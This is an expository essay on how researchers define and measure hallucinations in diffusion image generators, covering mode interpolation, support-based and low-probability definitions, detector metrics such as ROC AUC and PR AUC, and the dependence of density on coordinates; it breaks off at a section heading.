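# Defining and labelling hallucinations in generative image models

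## What a generative model learns, and what a detector is scored on

In research on image generators, a hallucination is, roughly, a generated picture containing something that never appeared in the training pictures. The standard example is a hand with six fingers. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (2024), Aithal, Maini and colleagues trained a generator on 5,000 photographs of hands against a plain white background. Some of the generated hands had six to eight fingers, and others had too few.

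The generator that produced the six-fingered hands was unconditional, which means it takes no prompt and turns random noise into a picture of the kind it learned from. If someone asks for a red car and gets a blue one, the picture can be checked against the request. The six-fingered hand has no request to check it against, and it isn't a bad copy of any particular photograph either. *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hallucinations from other failures partly because they arise independently of any prompt and often look quite plausible. Most people would still call the hand a mistake, but comparing it with a prompt or a source photograph can't explain why.

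A sixth finger is wrong roughly because every training photograph shows five, but "the training photographs" can mean two different things.

### The data distribution and the training set

The training set is the finite set of examples that the model learned from, and the data distribution is the probability distribution behind them. For example, a dataset of hand photographs might be made by repeatedly picking a person, picking one of their hands, letting them spread their fingers and taking a picture. If this procedure ran forever, some pictures would turn up more often than others, and the data distribution describes how often each kind would appear. The training set is the first 5,000 pictures. According to *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a book-length introduction, the goal of generative modelling is to use a finite number of samples from an unknown data distribution to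 train a model whose own distribution is as close as possible to the unknown one.

Distributions over pictures are hard to think about, because a colour picture of 128 by 128 pixels is a list of 49,152 numbers. So Aithal and colleagues also worked with a toy case in which each "picture" is a single number. The data distribution consists of three equal bell curves centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each sample is one of the three centres, chosen at random, plus a small random offset. They trained on 50,000 such numbers, nearly all of them within 0.15 of a centre.

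The density of a distribution at a point is the probability per unit of length there, or per unit of volume when there are more dimensions. In the toy case, the density at 2 is about 2.66. It can exceed 1 because it becomes a probability only when multiplied by a width. An interval of width 0.01 around 2 therefore holds about 2.7% of all draws. At 1.5, ten standard deviations from the nearest centres, the density is about 10⁻²¹. These values depend on the coordinates. Measuring the same numbers in hundredths lowers the peak density from 2.66 to 0.0266 without changing the draws.

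A mode is a region where a distribution concentrates its probability, with little or none between it and the next such region. The toy distribution has three modes, each a bell curve. A distribution's support is the smallest closed region that holds all of its probability. A bell curve gets extremely close to zero but never reaches it, so the toy distribution's support is the entire number line, including 1.5. If each bell curve were replaced by a flat block extending 0.1 to either side of its centre, the support would shrink to three short intervals that exclude 1.5. Training sets drawn from the two distributions would still have the same three clumps and empty gaps.

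The number 2.0137 is probably not among the 50,000 training points, but it is a plausible draw from the data distribution, so there is nothing wrong with generating it. A generator that could return only its training points would just be copying them. The number 1.5 is also missing from the training set, but it looks like a mistake, because only about seven in ten billion draws from the data distribution fall between 1.3 and 1.7. A sample of 100 million draws would most likely contain none in that range. When Aithal and colleagues drew 100 million numbers from a diffusion model trained on this data, some landed in the gaps between the bell curves.

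Why would a model that is supposed to match a distribution put anything there? Part of the answer may lie in how training measures closeness. A standard measure is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averages, over the real data, the logarithm of the data's density divided by the model's density. It treats two kinds of error very differently:

- If the model gives zero probability to a region that holds 1% of the real data, the divergence is infinite.
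- If the model spreads 99% of its probability exactly as the data do and scatters the other 1% where real data never fall, the divergence is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01.

The objective therefore penalises a model heavily for leaving out something real but only slightly for inventing something. Diffusion models train on a bound related to this objective, usually in a simplified form. I wouldn't attribute six-fingered hands entirely to the objective, but it has no term for fingers.

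### How a diffusion model makes a picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Training mixes random noise into a real picture at a chosen strength and adjusts a neural network until it can estimate the noise from the mixture. At the highest strength, nothing of the picture remains. To generate a picture, the model starts with pure noise, estimates the noise, removes a little of it, and repeats. Many versions also add back a small amount of fresh noise at each step. Aithal and colleagues used 1,000 noise levels in the toy case. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, generated hands in 40 steps.

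Up to a scaling factor, the noise estimate is also an estimate of the score, which is the gradient of the log density. The score points towards higher density. For the noise-free toy distribution, the score at 2.1 is −40, which points left, back towards 2. Around the halfway point between two modes, the score changes steeply, from about −192 at 1.48 (towards 1) to about +192 at 1.52 (towards 2). A network has to fit that steep change, and Aithal and colleagues found that theirs learned a smoothed version of it. When they generated with the true score instead of the learned one, no numbers appeared in the gaps between modes.

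Subtracting the network's noise estimate from the current noisy picture and rescaling gives a prediction of the final image at every step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* explains that the best possible prediction is the average of the possible clean pictures, weighted by how likely each is given the noisy one. This average may not resemble anything real. Suppose that in the toy case the noise at some step has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the noisy value is 1.5. The clean value is equally likely to be near 1 or near 2, so the best prediction is 1.5, which the data distribution almost never produces. If the noisy value rises to 1.6, the prediction jumps to about 1.89.

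As the noise shrinks, this prediction normally stabilizes. If it keeps changing late in the process, something may have gone wrong. A detector called trajectory variance therefore measures how much the prediction changes over chosen steps.

### How a detector earns its score

In this literature, a detector is any procedure that gives each generated sample a number meant to be higher for hallucinations. To test a detector, someone has to label each sample in a batch as hallucinated or not. Every measure of the detector's performance compares its numbers with these labels.

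The simplest detector flags every sample whose score is above a chosen threshold. Aithal and colleagues tested trajectory variance as the score on a generator of simple black-and-white pictures. Each training picture held at most one triangle, one square and one pentagon, but about 5% of the generated pictures showed the same shape twice. That 5% is the base rate, the share of samples labelled "hallucinated". At that rate, a batch of 2,000 pictures would contain about 100 hallucinated and 1,900 valid ones.

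Sensitivity is the share of hallucinated samples that the detector flags, and it was 95% (95 of 100). Specificity is the share of valid samples that it leaves unflagged, and it was also 95% (1,805 of 1,900). Precision is the share of flagged samples that are actually hallucinated. It was only 50%, because the 190 flagged samples included 95 valid ones.

On hands, the same method had lower sensitivity and specificity. It caught 80% of the 40 hallucinated hands and kept 81% of the 88 valid ones. Its precision, however, was about two thirds, higher than on the shapes, because nearly a third of the hands were hallucinated and a flag was therefore more likely to be correct. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, isolate this effect in a batch of 20 items. They hold sensitivity and specificity at 60% and cut the number of positives from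 ten to five, which lowers precision from 60% to 33%.

The choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so researchers often report measures that cover all thresholds. ROC AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly picked hallucinated sample gets a higher score than a randomly picked valid one. Random scoring gives an ROC AUC of 0.5, and a detector with an ROC AUC of 0.75 orders three in four such pairs correctly. PR AUC is the area under the precision-recall curve. One common way to compute it is to rank the samples from highest score to lowest, calculate the precision at each hallucinated sample, and average the results. In a long, randomly ordered list, every stretch has about the same mix of samples, so the chance level of PR AUC equals the base rate. With one hallucination for every ten valid samples, that is about 0.09.

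This makes PR AUC easy to misread. Sobieski and colleagues report that trajectory variance reached a PR AUC of 0.16 on generated human faces and 0.58 on generated handwritten digits. Their annotators marked about 8% of the faces and about 37% of the digits as hallucinated, so guessing would have scored roughly 0.08 and 0.37. Despite the large difference in PR AUC, the detector was weak on both, with ROC AUCs of 0.53 and 0.60. A detector can also have a high ROC AUC and a low PR AUC. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to measuring performance in image analysis, gives a simulated case with rare positives in which ROC AUC is a near-perfect 0.95 and average precision, the version of PR AUC just described, is 0.32.

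So which should one believe? Saito and Rehmsmeier prefer precision-recall curves when positives are rare, because a high ROC AUC can hide a flood of false alarms. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject that as a general rule. They derive a pair of formulas that make the relation exact. Let *t* be the number that the detector gives to a randomly chosen hallucinated sample, *F*(*t*) the share of valid samples above *t*, *A*(*t*) the share of all samples above *t*, and *b* the base rate. Then:

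ROC AUC = 1 − average of *F*(*t*)

PR AUC = 1 − (1 − *b*) × average of *F*(*t*)/*A*(*t*)

For a detector that guesses, *F* and *A* are equal, and the lower formula reduces to *b*, as it should. Apart from the base rate, the formulas differ only in the division by *A*(*t*). Because *A*(*t*) is small near the top of the list, mistakes there weigh more in PR AUC. Take five pictures, ordered from most to least suspicious: valid, hallucinated, valid, hallucinated, valid. Swapping the top two or swapping the third and fourth raises ROC AUC from 0.50 to 0.67 in either case. PR AUC rises from 0.50 to 0.75 with the first swap, but only to 0.58 with the second.

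McDermott and colleagues seem to me to be right that the choice of metric should depend on how the detector will be used, and not just on how rare hallucinations are. Someone who plans to discard the most suspicious few per cent of pictures has good reason to care most about the top of the ranking, while someone comparing detectors with no particular use in mind has no reason to weight some mistakes more than others. In either case, a PR AUC is close to meaningless unless the base rate is reported with it.

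### Four definitions

All these measures take the labels as given. If the same pictures are relabelled, every measure can change even though the detector has not. Labellers need some idea of what a hallucination is, and the literature offers four.

- Aithal and colleagues call a sample a hallucination when it lies outside the support of the data distribution.
- A definition by low probability sets a cut-off instead, as when Sobieski and colleagues, working with a grid of bell curves, count every point more than three standard deviations from the nearest mode.
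- A structural definition, which Fu and colleagues apply to counting, picks out samples that look realistic but break a rule of form that the training data obey, such as five fingers to a hand.
- For systems that reconstruct a picture from a measurement, *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines hallucination as meaningful image content that the reconstruction introduces or amplifies and that the measurement does not justify.

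## Hallucination as a sample outside the support

Aithal and colleagues count a generated sample as a hallucination if it lies entirely outside the support of the real data distribution. The support of a Gaussian distribution covers the whole space, so for Gaussians they instead use "a region with negligible probability".

Defining a hallucination as a sample outside the support of the data distribution has several advantages. The definition applies even when there is no prompt, because the data distribution exists without one. It doesn't depend on taste, since a hand with six fingers is a hallucination only if the distribution contains no such hands, however ugly or beautiful it is. It also doesn't require a list of rules, whose writer would have to anticipate every mistake. Finally, it offers a mechanism. If the support consists of separate regions, and diffusion models have a specific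 reason to generate samples in the gaps between them, then hallucination is one kind of error with one explanation, rather than a label for everything that looks wrong.

### The epsilon-hallucination set

Let *q*(*x*) be the density of the data distribution at *x*, and let ε (epsilon) be a cut-off. The ε-hallucination set is

*H* = {*x* : *q*(*x*) < ε}

and everything else makes up the ε-support set. Aithal and colleagues typically set ε to zero or to something vanishingly small.

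Setting ε = 0 doesn't work, though. A density is never negative, so no *x* satisfies *q*(*x*) < 0 and no sample can be a hallucination. This is surely a slip, and later papers repair it by writing "at most ε" instead of "less than ε". In *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026) do this and note that ε = 0 then picks out the points where the density is zero. If the toy distribution consists of three flat blocks, the repaired set contains 1.5, as it should. If it consists of three bell curves, the set is still empty at ε = 0, so ε must be small but positive.

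Even the repaired formula doesn't quite match the verbal definition. For example, if a distribution on the numbers from −1 to 1 has density |*x*| at *x*, its density at 0 is zero, so 0 is a hallucination under the formula. But 0 is in the support, because every interval around it has positive probability. This mismatch is harmless in practice, since a generator would almost never produce exactly 0.

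Formally, mode interpolation occurs when *x* and *y* both belong to the ε-support set and the model generates a blend of the two, θ*x* + (1 − θ)*y*, that falls in the ε-hallucination set. With *x* = 1, *y* = 2 and θ = 0.5, the blend is 1.5.

### Shapes, bell curves and a grid

The definition works best on Simple Shapes, a dataset of triangles, squares and pentagons, because its support is known exactly. Aithal and colleagues divided each 64-by-64 picture into three columns. The first can hold a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with probability 0.5. This gives eight equally likely combinations, including an empty picture. A picture with two squares has a probability of exactly zero, so the choice of ε doesn't matter. The model was trained on 5,000 of these pictures, yet 5% of the pictures it generated had repeated shapes.

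The model's pictures with two solid white squares don't fit the formula for mode interpolation, because an equal blend of a picture with a square at the top and one with a square at the bottom would have two grey squares. Aithal and colleagues therefore say that in this dataset the interpolation happens in representation space, meaning among the numbers inside the network, rather than among the pixels. Their evidence is a two-dimensional map of the activity in the network's narrowest layer, where pictures with two squares land between pictures with a square at the top and pictures with a square at the bottom. They made the map with t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbours together but can badly distort the layout of larger groups. A cluster that sits between two others on the map may not sit between them in the network, so the evidence is weaker than they claim when they write "concretely confirms".

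The bell curves fit the formula much better. Using 100 million samples for the one-dimensional mixture, Aithal and colleagues found that the rate of gap samples fell as they added training data and when they used more denoising steps. When they moved the third curve from 3 to 4, far fewer samples landed between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. Bhosale and colleagues counted only about 5 hallucinations per 100,000 samples on a similar mixture with centres at 1, 1.5 and 2.

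Two dimensions allow a sharper test, because a sample can miss the modes without lying between any two of them. Aithal and colleagues arranged 25 bell curves in a square grid and trained a model on 100,000 points. The samples that missed the modes formed lines between horizontal and vertical neighbours, with hardly any on the diagonals. When they rotated the grid into a diamond, the lines rotated with it.

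Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, use geometry to explain the empty diagonals. For any point and any rectangle, the squared distances to one pair of opposite corners have the same sum as the squared distances to the other pair. Suppose a sample's two nearest modes are opposite corners of a grid cell, and the other two corners are clearly farther away than the nearest one. The sums can then be equal only if one of the two nearest modes is much farther away than the other. The sample is therefore not meaningfully between them, and the closer one pulls it in.

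Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on the grid, then trained each new model on samples from the previous one. By generation 20, the 25 modes had nearly merged into one. With Simple Shapes, the share of pictures with repeated shapes rose steeply from one generation to the next. This makes the definition ambiguous, because the second model's training data include pictures with two squares, so such pictures lie inside the support of the distribution it learned from. They are hallucinations only relative to the original distribution, which Aithal and colleagues use as their reference.

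### The case for the smoothed score

Aithal and colleagues attribute samples in the gaps between modes to the network's smoothed estimate of the score. Between two modes, the estimated score switches too gradually from pulling toward one to pulling toward the other, particularly over roughly the last 20 of the 1,000 steps, when little noise is left. A sample near the middle therefore gets only a weak push, and generation can end before it reaches either mode.

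Bhosale and colleagues tested this by smoothing the score in two separate experiments. One penalised large weights in the network, which limits how sharply its output can change, and the other used a smaller training set. Both made the learned score smoother and put more samples in the gaps. The researchers then added a training penalty that makes the score sharper. The hallucination rate fell from about 5.2 to 2.7 per 100,000 on the one-dimensional mixture and from 11% to 5% on photographs of hands, but only from 1.18% to 1.08% on the grid. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a correlation, although the grid result suggests that smoothing, or at least the part this penalty can remove, isn't the only cause.

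Their theorem supports the explanation less than the experiments do. It gives a lower bound on the model's density at a point outside the support:

model density ≥ *C* · exp(−*S*δ − *L*δ²/2)

Here δ is the distance to the support, *C* is the lowest model density on the support, *S* is the largest size of the learned score nearby, and *L* limits how fast that score can change. A smoother score has a smaller *L*, which raises the lower bound. But a higher lower bound doesn't mean more probability, because a model with a sharp score could have a low one and still put plenty of samples in the gap. The theorem does establish that the model's density outside the support is never zero, but that already follows from the random noise in the denoising steps.

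Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, left the trained network alone and sharpened its score during generation, by subtracting a multiple of the score's second derivative. Among 100,000 samples from the one-dimensional mixture, the number between modes fell from 250 to 28. On the grid it fell from 1,627 to 365. Their results on 1,000 pictures of shapes are more awkward:

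| Generated picture | Ordinary score | Sharpened score |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a shape | 6.0% | 2.1% |
| Contains an unknown shape | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Has no shape and is mostly noise | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Good | 92.1% | 92.0% |

Chandran and colleagues label only the pictures in the top row as hallucinations, and by that label sharpening reduced the rate by about two thirds. But unknown shapes and noisy blanks also lie outside the support. If they are included, as the definition requires, 7.9% of the pictures were hallucinations before sharpening and 8.0% afterwards. Sharpening reduced interpolation but increased the other kinds of pictures that never occur in the data.

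A more basic problem with treating smoothness as a defect is that a model needs it to produce new pictures. A network trained on a finite set of pictures has no access to the score of the data distribution. The score that fits its training set perfectly is the score of the training set itself, and *Training-Free Generative Sampling via Moment-Matched Score Smoothing* (2026) notes that running the process exactly with that score returns only the training examples. Such a model would never hallucinate, but it would never make a new picture either. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) shows that when the training points lie along a curve, smoothing their score can make new samples fill in the curve between them. The same smoothing that fills in missing parts of one mode can therefore also produce samples in the gap between modes. These two effects are easy to tell apart in the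 toy case, where the true distribution is available, but not in pictures of hands, where it isn't.

### Interpolation with the exact score

Aithal and colleagues saw no mode interpolation when they generated samples with the true score, but Ashiq and colleagues write that the mechanism behind it can arise even with the true score. Both results hold because they concern different questions.

Ashiq and colleagues compare two ways of generating from the same trained network. DDPM (the denoising diffusion probabilistic model) adds a little fresh noise at each step. DDIM (the denoising diffusion implicit model) does not, so the starting noise determines its path. On the 25-mode grid, 7.8% of DDIM's samples were mode interpolations, compared with 0.5% of DDPM's. The gap remained when they gave DDIM many more steps, so its usual practice of skipping steps to save time does not seem to explain the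 difference.

Their analysis goes like this. Once the noise has shrunk enough, a DDIM path heads for the line segment between its two nearest modes and then moves along it. At the midpoint of the segment the two pulls cancel. The balance is unstable, like that of a ball on top of a hill, so any path slightly to one side will eventually roll down to a mode. But a ball very near the top starts slowly. If the distance from the midpoint can grow at a rate of at most Λ, a path that begins at distance *d* needs at least

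(1/Λ) · ln(*r*/*d*)

units of time to get as far as *r*. Starting ten times closer adds ln(10)/Λ to the wait. If generation ends first, the sample stays in the gap. DDPM's fresh noise makes this much less likely, because it keeps knocking the ball off the top.

All of this holds for the exact score, but only for a path that is already close to the midpoint with little time left. The exact score practically never produces such a path. Ashiq and colleagues report in an appendix that both samplers, when started from pure noise and run with the exact score, reproduce the data distribution and have a hallucination rate of zero. Aithal and colleagues ran the same experiment and got the same result.

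So the network's errors bring paths into the danger zone, and the sampler determines how many get out. Ashiq and colleagues measured the two parts separately for the learned score:

| | DDIM | DDPM |
|---|---|---|
| Paths that come near a midpoint late in generation | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Share of those that end as interpolations | 73.5% | 10.3% |
| Share of all other paths that end as interpolations | 0.6% | 0.1% |

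DDIM's paths enter the zone a little over twice as often and are about seven times as likely to get stuck there, so most of the difference comes from how often paths escape.

The two explanations also fit together. Ashiq and colleagues show that errors in the score can speed up or slow down the departure from the midpoint, depending on their direction, and can even make the midpoint stable, so that nearby paths move towards it. Smoothing makes the score change more gradually at the midpoint, which is an error in the direction that slows departure. It would therefore both let paths into the region around the midpoint and make it harder for them to leave.

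The definition identifies an outcome and leaves the cause open. The point 1.5 is outside the effective support no matter how a sample got there. With the network held fixed, changing only the sampler moved the hallucination rate by a factor of about 16, and nobody could have predicted that from *q*(*x*). The definition is also compatible with other accounts of the cause. Sobieski and colleagues, for example, trace structural hallucinations to unstable regions in which the model's samples vary in more independent directions than the real data do. Findings about one dataset don't necessarily carry over to another. More denoising steps meant fewer stray samples on the bell curves, but when Bhosale and colleagues generated pictures of chessboards, 62% of the boards were invalid with 50 steps and 66% with 250, with no clear trend in between.

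### The thin-surface objection

The main technical objection applies whatever the cause. A photograph of a hand may consist of 49,152 numbers, but they can't all vary independently, because pose, skin tone, camera angle and lighting largely determine them. Researchers therefore often assume that images lie on one or more thin surfaces, called manifolds, with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. Bhosale and colleagues make this assumption in their proof.

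If every data point lies on a circle of radius 1 in the plane, the data distribution has no density over the plane, so *q*(*x*) is undefined. The density would have to be zero off the circle. Because the circle has no area, any finite density on it would also give a probability of zero, but the total probability must be 1. Bhosale and colleagues recognize this problem and refer to an "effective data density" in such cases, but they don't define it.

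The support still exists and is the circle, but almost every point lies outside it, including one at distance 1.000001 from the centre. A model that spreads its samples over an area, however narrow, produces a point on the circle with probability zero. Bhosale and colleagues assume that their model has a density over pixel space. If the support is also thin, every picture the model generates is a hallucination, whether the hands are perfect or six-fingered, because pixel noise too slight to see is enough to put a picture outside the support.

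Camera sensors add noise to every pixel, so the set of real photographs isn't thin. If this noise follows a bell curve, it has no outer limit, so every possible picture has some minuscule density and nothing lies outside the support. Taken literally, then, the definition makes every generated image a hallucination if the data are free of noise, and none if they contain this kind of noise.

The better reply is to add a tolerance. One can blur the data distribution slightly, so that a density exists, and use a small positive ε, or count a sample as a hallucination only if it lies farther than some distance from the support. Aithal and colleagues already allow for something like this with their clause about negligible probability. In the circle example, a tolerance means that the point at 1.000001 is no longer a hallucination but the centre still is.

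A tolerance is harder to set for pictures, because it has to allow harmless differences and still exclude real ones. Suppose that in Simple Shapes black is 0, white is 1, and each square measures 10 by 10 pixels. A second square changes 100 pixels by 1 each, so the picture lies at a distance of √100 = 10 from the nearest valid one. Adding random grain with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each of a valid picture's 4,096 pixels moves it by about 0.05 × √4,096 = 3.2. A tolerance of 5 would allow the grain and exclude the extra square. But grain of 0.16 moves the picture by 10.2, slightly more than the extra square does, and most people would call the result a grainy picture with one square. A single tolerance in pixel space can't separate graininess from a wrong count, because pixel distance doesn't track the differences people care about.

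Adding a tolerance also makes the definition depend on the choice of coordinates. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates maps the support and the samples together, so a sample outside the support stays outside. But the change alters densities and distances, so a fixed cut-off can exclude a different set of samples. The tolerance makes the definition usable, but it introduces arbitrary choices that the exact definition avoids.

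In *From Hallucination to Reliability*, a philosophical paper on generative models in science, Rathkopf (2025) draws a different conclusion from the same geometry. If real data lie on several thin surfaces in a huge space, a model that interpolates will sometimes produce samples between them. Rathkopf takes this as one reason to think that hallucinations are inevitable, even with better training or a different architecture.

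### What later papers kept and changed

Some papers adopt the definition almost unchanged. *When to Lock Attention* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to video editing, with the density "at most ε" and ε allowed to be zero, and repeats the smoothing explanation. The definition motivates the system, but the system never estimates the data density. It computes trajectory variance and holds the background closer to the original video when the variance is high.

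Papers that use Gaussian mixtures set a numerical threshold for hallucination. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) counts a sample on the 25-mode grid as a hallucination if its density is below the density at four standard deviations from the nearest mode. Bhosale and colleagues set the threshold at six standard deviations, and Chandran and colleagues use a distance from the modes. Ashiq and colleagues require a sample to lie more than five standard deviations from every mode and also within five standard deviations of a line segment between two modes. They exclude samples that are far from both the modes and the segments (fewer than 0.01%). This definition makes sense for a study of interpolation, but it makes interpolation part of the label, so a dataset labelled this way can't show whether hallucinations have other causes.

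The largest revision comes from Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Decomposition for Hallucination-Aware Video Sampling*. They keep the form of the set and change what *q* refers to, in three ways:

- The density is conditional on the prompt. If the prompt asks for a red car, a video of a blue one has a very low density, so a mismatch with the prompt becomes a hallucination.
- It applies to a video's latent code, the compressed version that the generator works with, and not to the pixels.
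- It describes real videos, which Zheng and colleagues distinguish from the videos in the training data.

The last change matters most, because if the training data included cartoons in which balls bounce higher each time, a video of such a ball would lie inside the support of the training distribution but outside that of real videos. Zheng and colleagues then divide hallucinations by whether they have low or high density under the model. A video of a ball that suddenly jumps across the room may have low density, while one of a ball that bounces higher and higher without added energy may have high density. In the second case, steering towards videos with higher density will not help, however strong the steering is. They admit that the distribution of real videos is inaccessible, so nobody can directly identify the members of either group.

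Rathkopf rejects the standard altogether. He accepts that filtering out samples between modes is reasonable for synthetic data, where the process behind the data is known. In science, a sample between known modes may be an error or a discovery, and a definition based on the data distribution can't distinguish the two. Chandran and colleagues similarly consider their own method less suitable for designing new proteins, because the new designs might lie in the uncertain regions. Rathkopf instead asks whether an output misrepresents what it is supposed to be about, and whether the model introduced the mistake itself. An error copied from the training data isn't a hallucination on his account. Nor is it one under the support definition, since anything the data distribution produces lies within its support. The two definitions differ on a correct result that the data distribution would never have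 produced, which is a hallucination under the support definition but not under Rathkopf's.

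## Hallucination as a sample of low probability

A bell curve has positive density everywhere, so anyone who models data with bell curves has to decide how improbable a sample must be to count as a hallucination. The low-probability definition sets an explicit cut-off for the density. For well-separated bell curves of equal width and weight, a hallucination is then a sample more than a certain number of standard deviations from every mode.

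In the three-mode mixture, with centres at 1, 2 and 3 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the number 1.5 is possible, but a perfect sampler would almost never produce it. If a trained model produces such numbers within an afternoon of sampling, the fact that they are possible in principle hardly matters.

### Where to put the cut-off

At a distance of *k* standard deviations from a mode, the density of this mixture is about 2.66 × exp(−*k*²/2). In a round two-dimensional bell curve, the share of draws that land more than *k* standard deviations from the centre is exactly exp(−*k*²/2). This share is larger than in one dimension because a sample can deviate in more directions.

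| Distance from the mode, in standard deviations | Density in the three-mode mixture | Perfect draws beyond it, per million (one dimension) | Perfect draws beyond it, per million (two dimensions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.03 | 2,700 | 11,100 |
| 4 | 0.0009 | 63 | 335 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.6 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 0.00000004 | 0.002 | 0.015 |

For the one-dimensional mixture, Aithal and colleagues label a sample as a hallucination if it has negligible probability, for example if it is more than six standard deviations from the mean. A perfect sampler would produce such a sample about twice in a billion draws, so even their 100 million samples should contain none. Sobieski and colleagues use a threshold of three standard deviations on the two-dimensional grid, so even a perfect sampler would have a hallucination rate of 1.1%.

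Sobieski and colleagues credit their rule to Aithal and colleagues, and Bhosale and colleagues credit the same source with a six-sigma rule for the grid. But Aithal and colleagues state the six-sigma rule only for the one-dimensional case. Neither their main text nor their appendix gives a threshold for the grid, so the two later papers supplied different ones.

The choice of threshold matters quite a lot, because a three-sigma rule counts samples from modes that the model has made too wide as well as samples that fall between modes. Sobieski and colleagues generated 16,384 grid samples with each method, and the hallucination rate was 20.2% with ordinary sampling and 8.9% with their own correction, Intrinsic Quenching. A perfect sampler would have produced about 182 "hallucinations", or 1.1%. If every mode were 68% too wide and nothing fell between modes, about 20% of the samples would still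 be more than three standard deviations out, but only about 0.2% would be more than six out. The rate alone therefore can't separate blurry modes from mode interpolation.

A model can also get a lower hallucination rate than a perfect sampler by producing less varied samples. When Sobieski and colleagues applied their correction to every sample, the samples collapsed onto the centres of the modes and lost almost all their spread. Under a distance rule, such a model would have a hallucination rate near zero, compared with 1.1% for the perfect sampler. They restored most of the spread by leaving stable samples uncorrected, but the collapsed version would have scored better on hallucination rate alone.

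A strict rule has the opposite weakness, as it can exclude most of the gap between centres. Bhosale and colleagues' one-dimensional mixture has centres at 1, 1.5 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.035, so a six-sigma rule excludes everything within 0.21 of a centre. Between the first two centres, only samples from 1.21 to 1.29, 16% of the distance, count as hallucinations. In the mixture with centres at 1, 2 and 3, the rule covers 40% of the distance. The same rule can therefore cover quite different portions of the gap in different papers.

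One sensible approach is to choose the cut-off according to the number of samples. With 16,384 samples on a grid, a cut-off of 4.5 standard deviations would, on average, mislabel fewer than one sample from a perfect sampler as a hallucination. A much higher cut-off would miss real hallucinations while preventing few additional false ones. The approach works only because the true distribution is known and its modes are far enough apart to leave a gap between them.

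### Rare samples that aren't errors

If a perfect sampler sometimes produces points beyond a cut-off, that cut-off will also label some real data as hallucinations. The three-sigma rule, for example, would label about 1,100 of the 100,000 points in Aithal and colleagues' grid training set as hallucinations. Bhosale and colleagues avoid this by requiring that their labelling procedures flag no real samples, which a cut-off of six standard deviations achieves for practical purposes.

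The conflict is harder to avoid with photographs. Sobieski and colleagues' annotators looked at 128 real hands before labelling generated ones, because the dataset contains unusual hand and finger positions that should not count as hallucinations. A density cut-off can't distinguish a real but unusual pose from an impossible hand when both have low density.

A density cut-off can also label an entire category as hallucination. Suppose the third mode of the toy mixture holds only 1% of the probability, and the other two share the rest equally. The third mode's peak density drops from 2.66 to 0.08. A cut-off of 0.1 then labels every number near 3 a hallucination, including 3 itself, even though one training example in a hundred comes from that mode.

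A rare outcome can also have the same density as a common one. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2021) constructs a picture from random pixels, nearly all of them shades of black. About one pixel in a thousand is white, and a viewer would pick out the white pixels as odd. But the shades of black occupy a thousand times as much of colour space as the shades of white, so the two groups have the same density. Only a third group, a dark grey that makes up one pixel in ten thousand, has a lower density. A rule that treats low-density pixels as anomalies would therefore flag the grey pixels and miss the white ones.

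### The same data in other coordinates

In the pixel example, the result depends on how much room each colour takes up, which depends on the scale for measuring colour. If *f* is a smooth, invertible change of coordinates on a line, the density after the change is

new density at *f*(*x*) = old density at *x* ÷ |*f*′(*x*)|

The density falls where *f* stretches the line and rises where *f* squeezes it. Suppose, for example, that pixel brightness *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If we record *x*² instead, the density becomes 1/(2*x*), which is 5 for a dark pixel with *x* = 0.1 and 0.56 for a bright one with *x* = 0.9. A cut-off that flags densities below 0.6 flags no pixels on the first scale, but on the second it flags one in six of the same pixels, those brighter than 0.83.

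A more extreme change makes a density cut-off useless. Replacing each number in the three-mode mixture with the share of the distribution that lies below it turns 1.5 into ⅓ and 2 into ½. The new numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so they all have density 1. The stretch from 1.3 to 1.7 now takes up less than a billionth of that interval, but its points have the same density as those in the modes.

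Le Lan and Dinh show that the same trick works in any number of dimensions for distributions with positive density over a convex region. They also prove two stronger results:

- Changing a single coordinate is enough to give the points almost any densities one likes, including a complete reversal of their order.
- In two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomalous one while leaving the overall distribution exactly as it was.

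They argue that whether something is an anomaly should depend on the thing itself, so an invertible change in its description shouldn't change whether it counts as one. Density rules violate this principle of invariance even when the density is known perfectly.

Le Lan and Dinh largely concede that nobody would choose such perverse coordinates, but they point out that pixels are already the product of lens and sensor design, image processing and resizing, none of which anyone chose to make density a good guide to anomalies. The theorems allow that density in pixel space may work, but they show that its success would depend partly on the pixel coordinates. Someone who relies on density should therefore be able to explain why those coordinates are suitable. Photographs require much more explanation than a mixture of bell curves, where everyone uses the same numbers.

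Le Lan and Dinh instead recommend dividing the data's density by that of a background distribution, which represents where anomalies come from. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. They don't apply this to hallucinations, but the natural background would be the generator's own distribution. A sample would then be a hallucination if its density were far higher under the generator's distribution than under the data distribution. For a perfect sampler the ratio is 1 everywhere, so its hallucination rate would be zero rather than the 1.1% floor. The drawbacks are that this definition requires both densities and that the same picture could be a hallucination from one generator and a legitimate sample from another.

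### Why typical pictures aren't the densest

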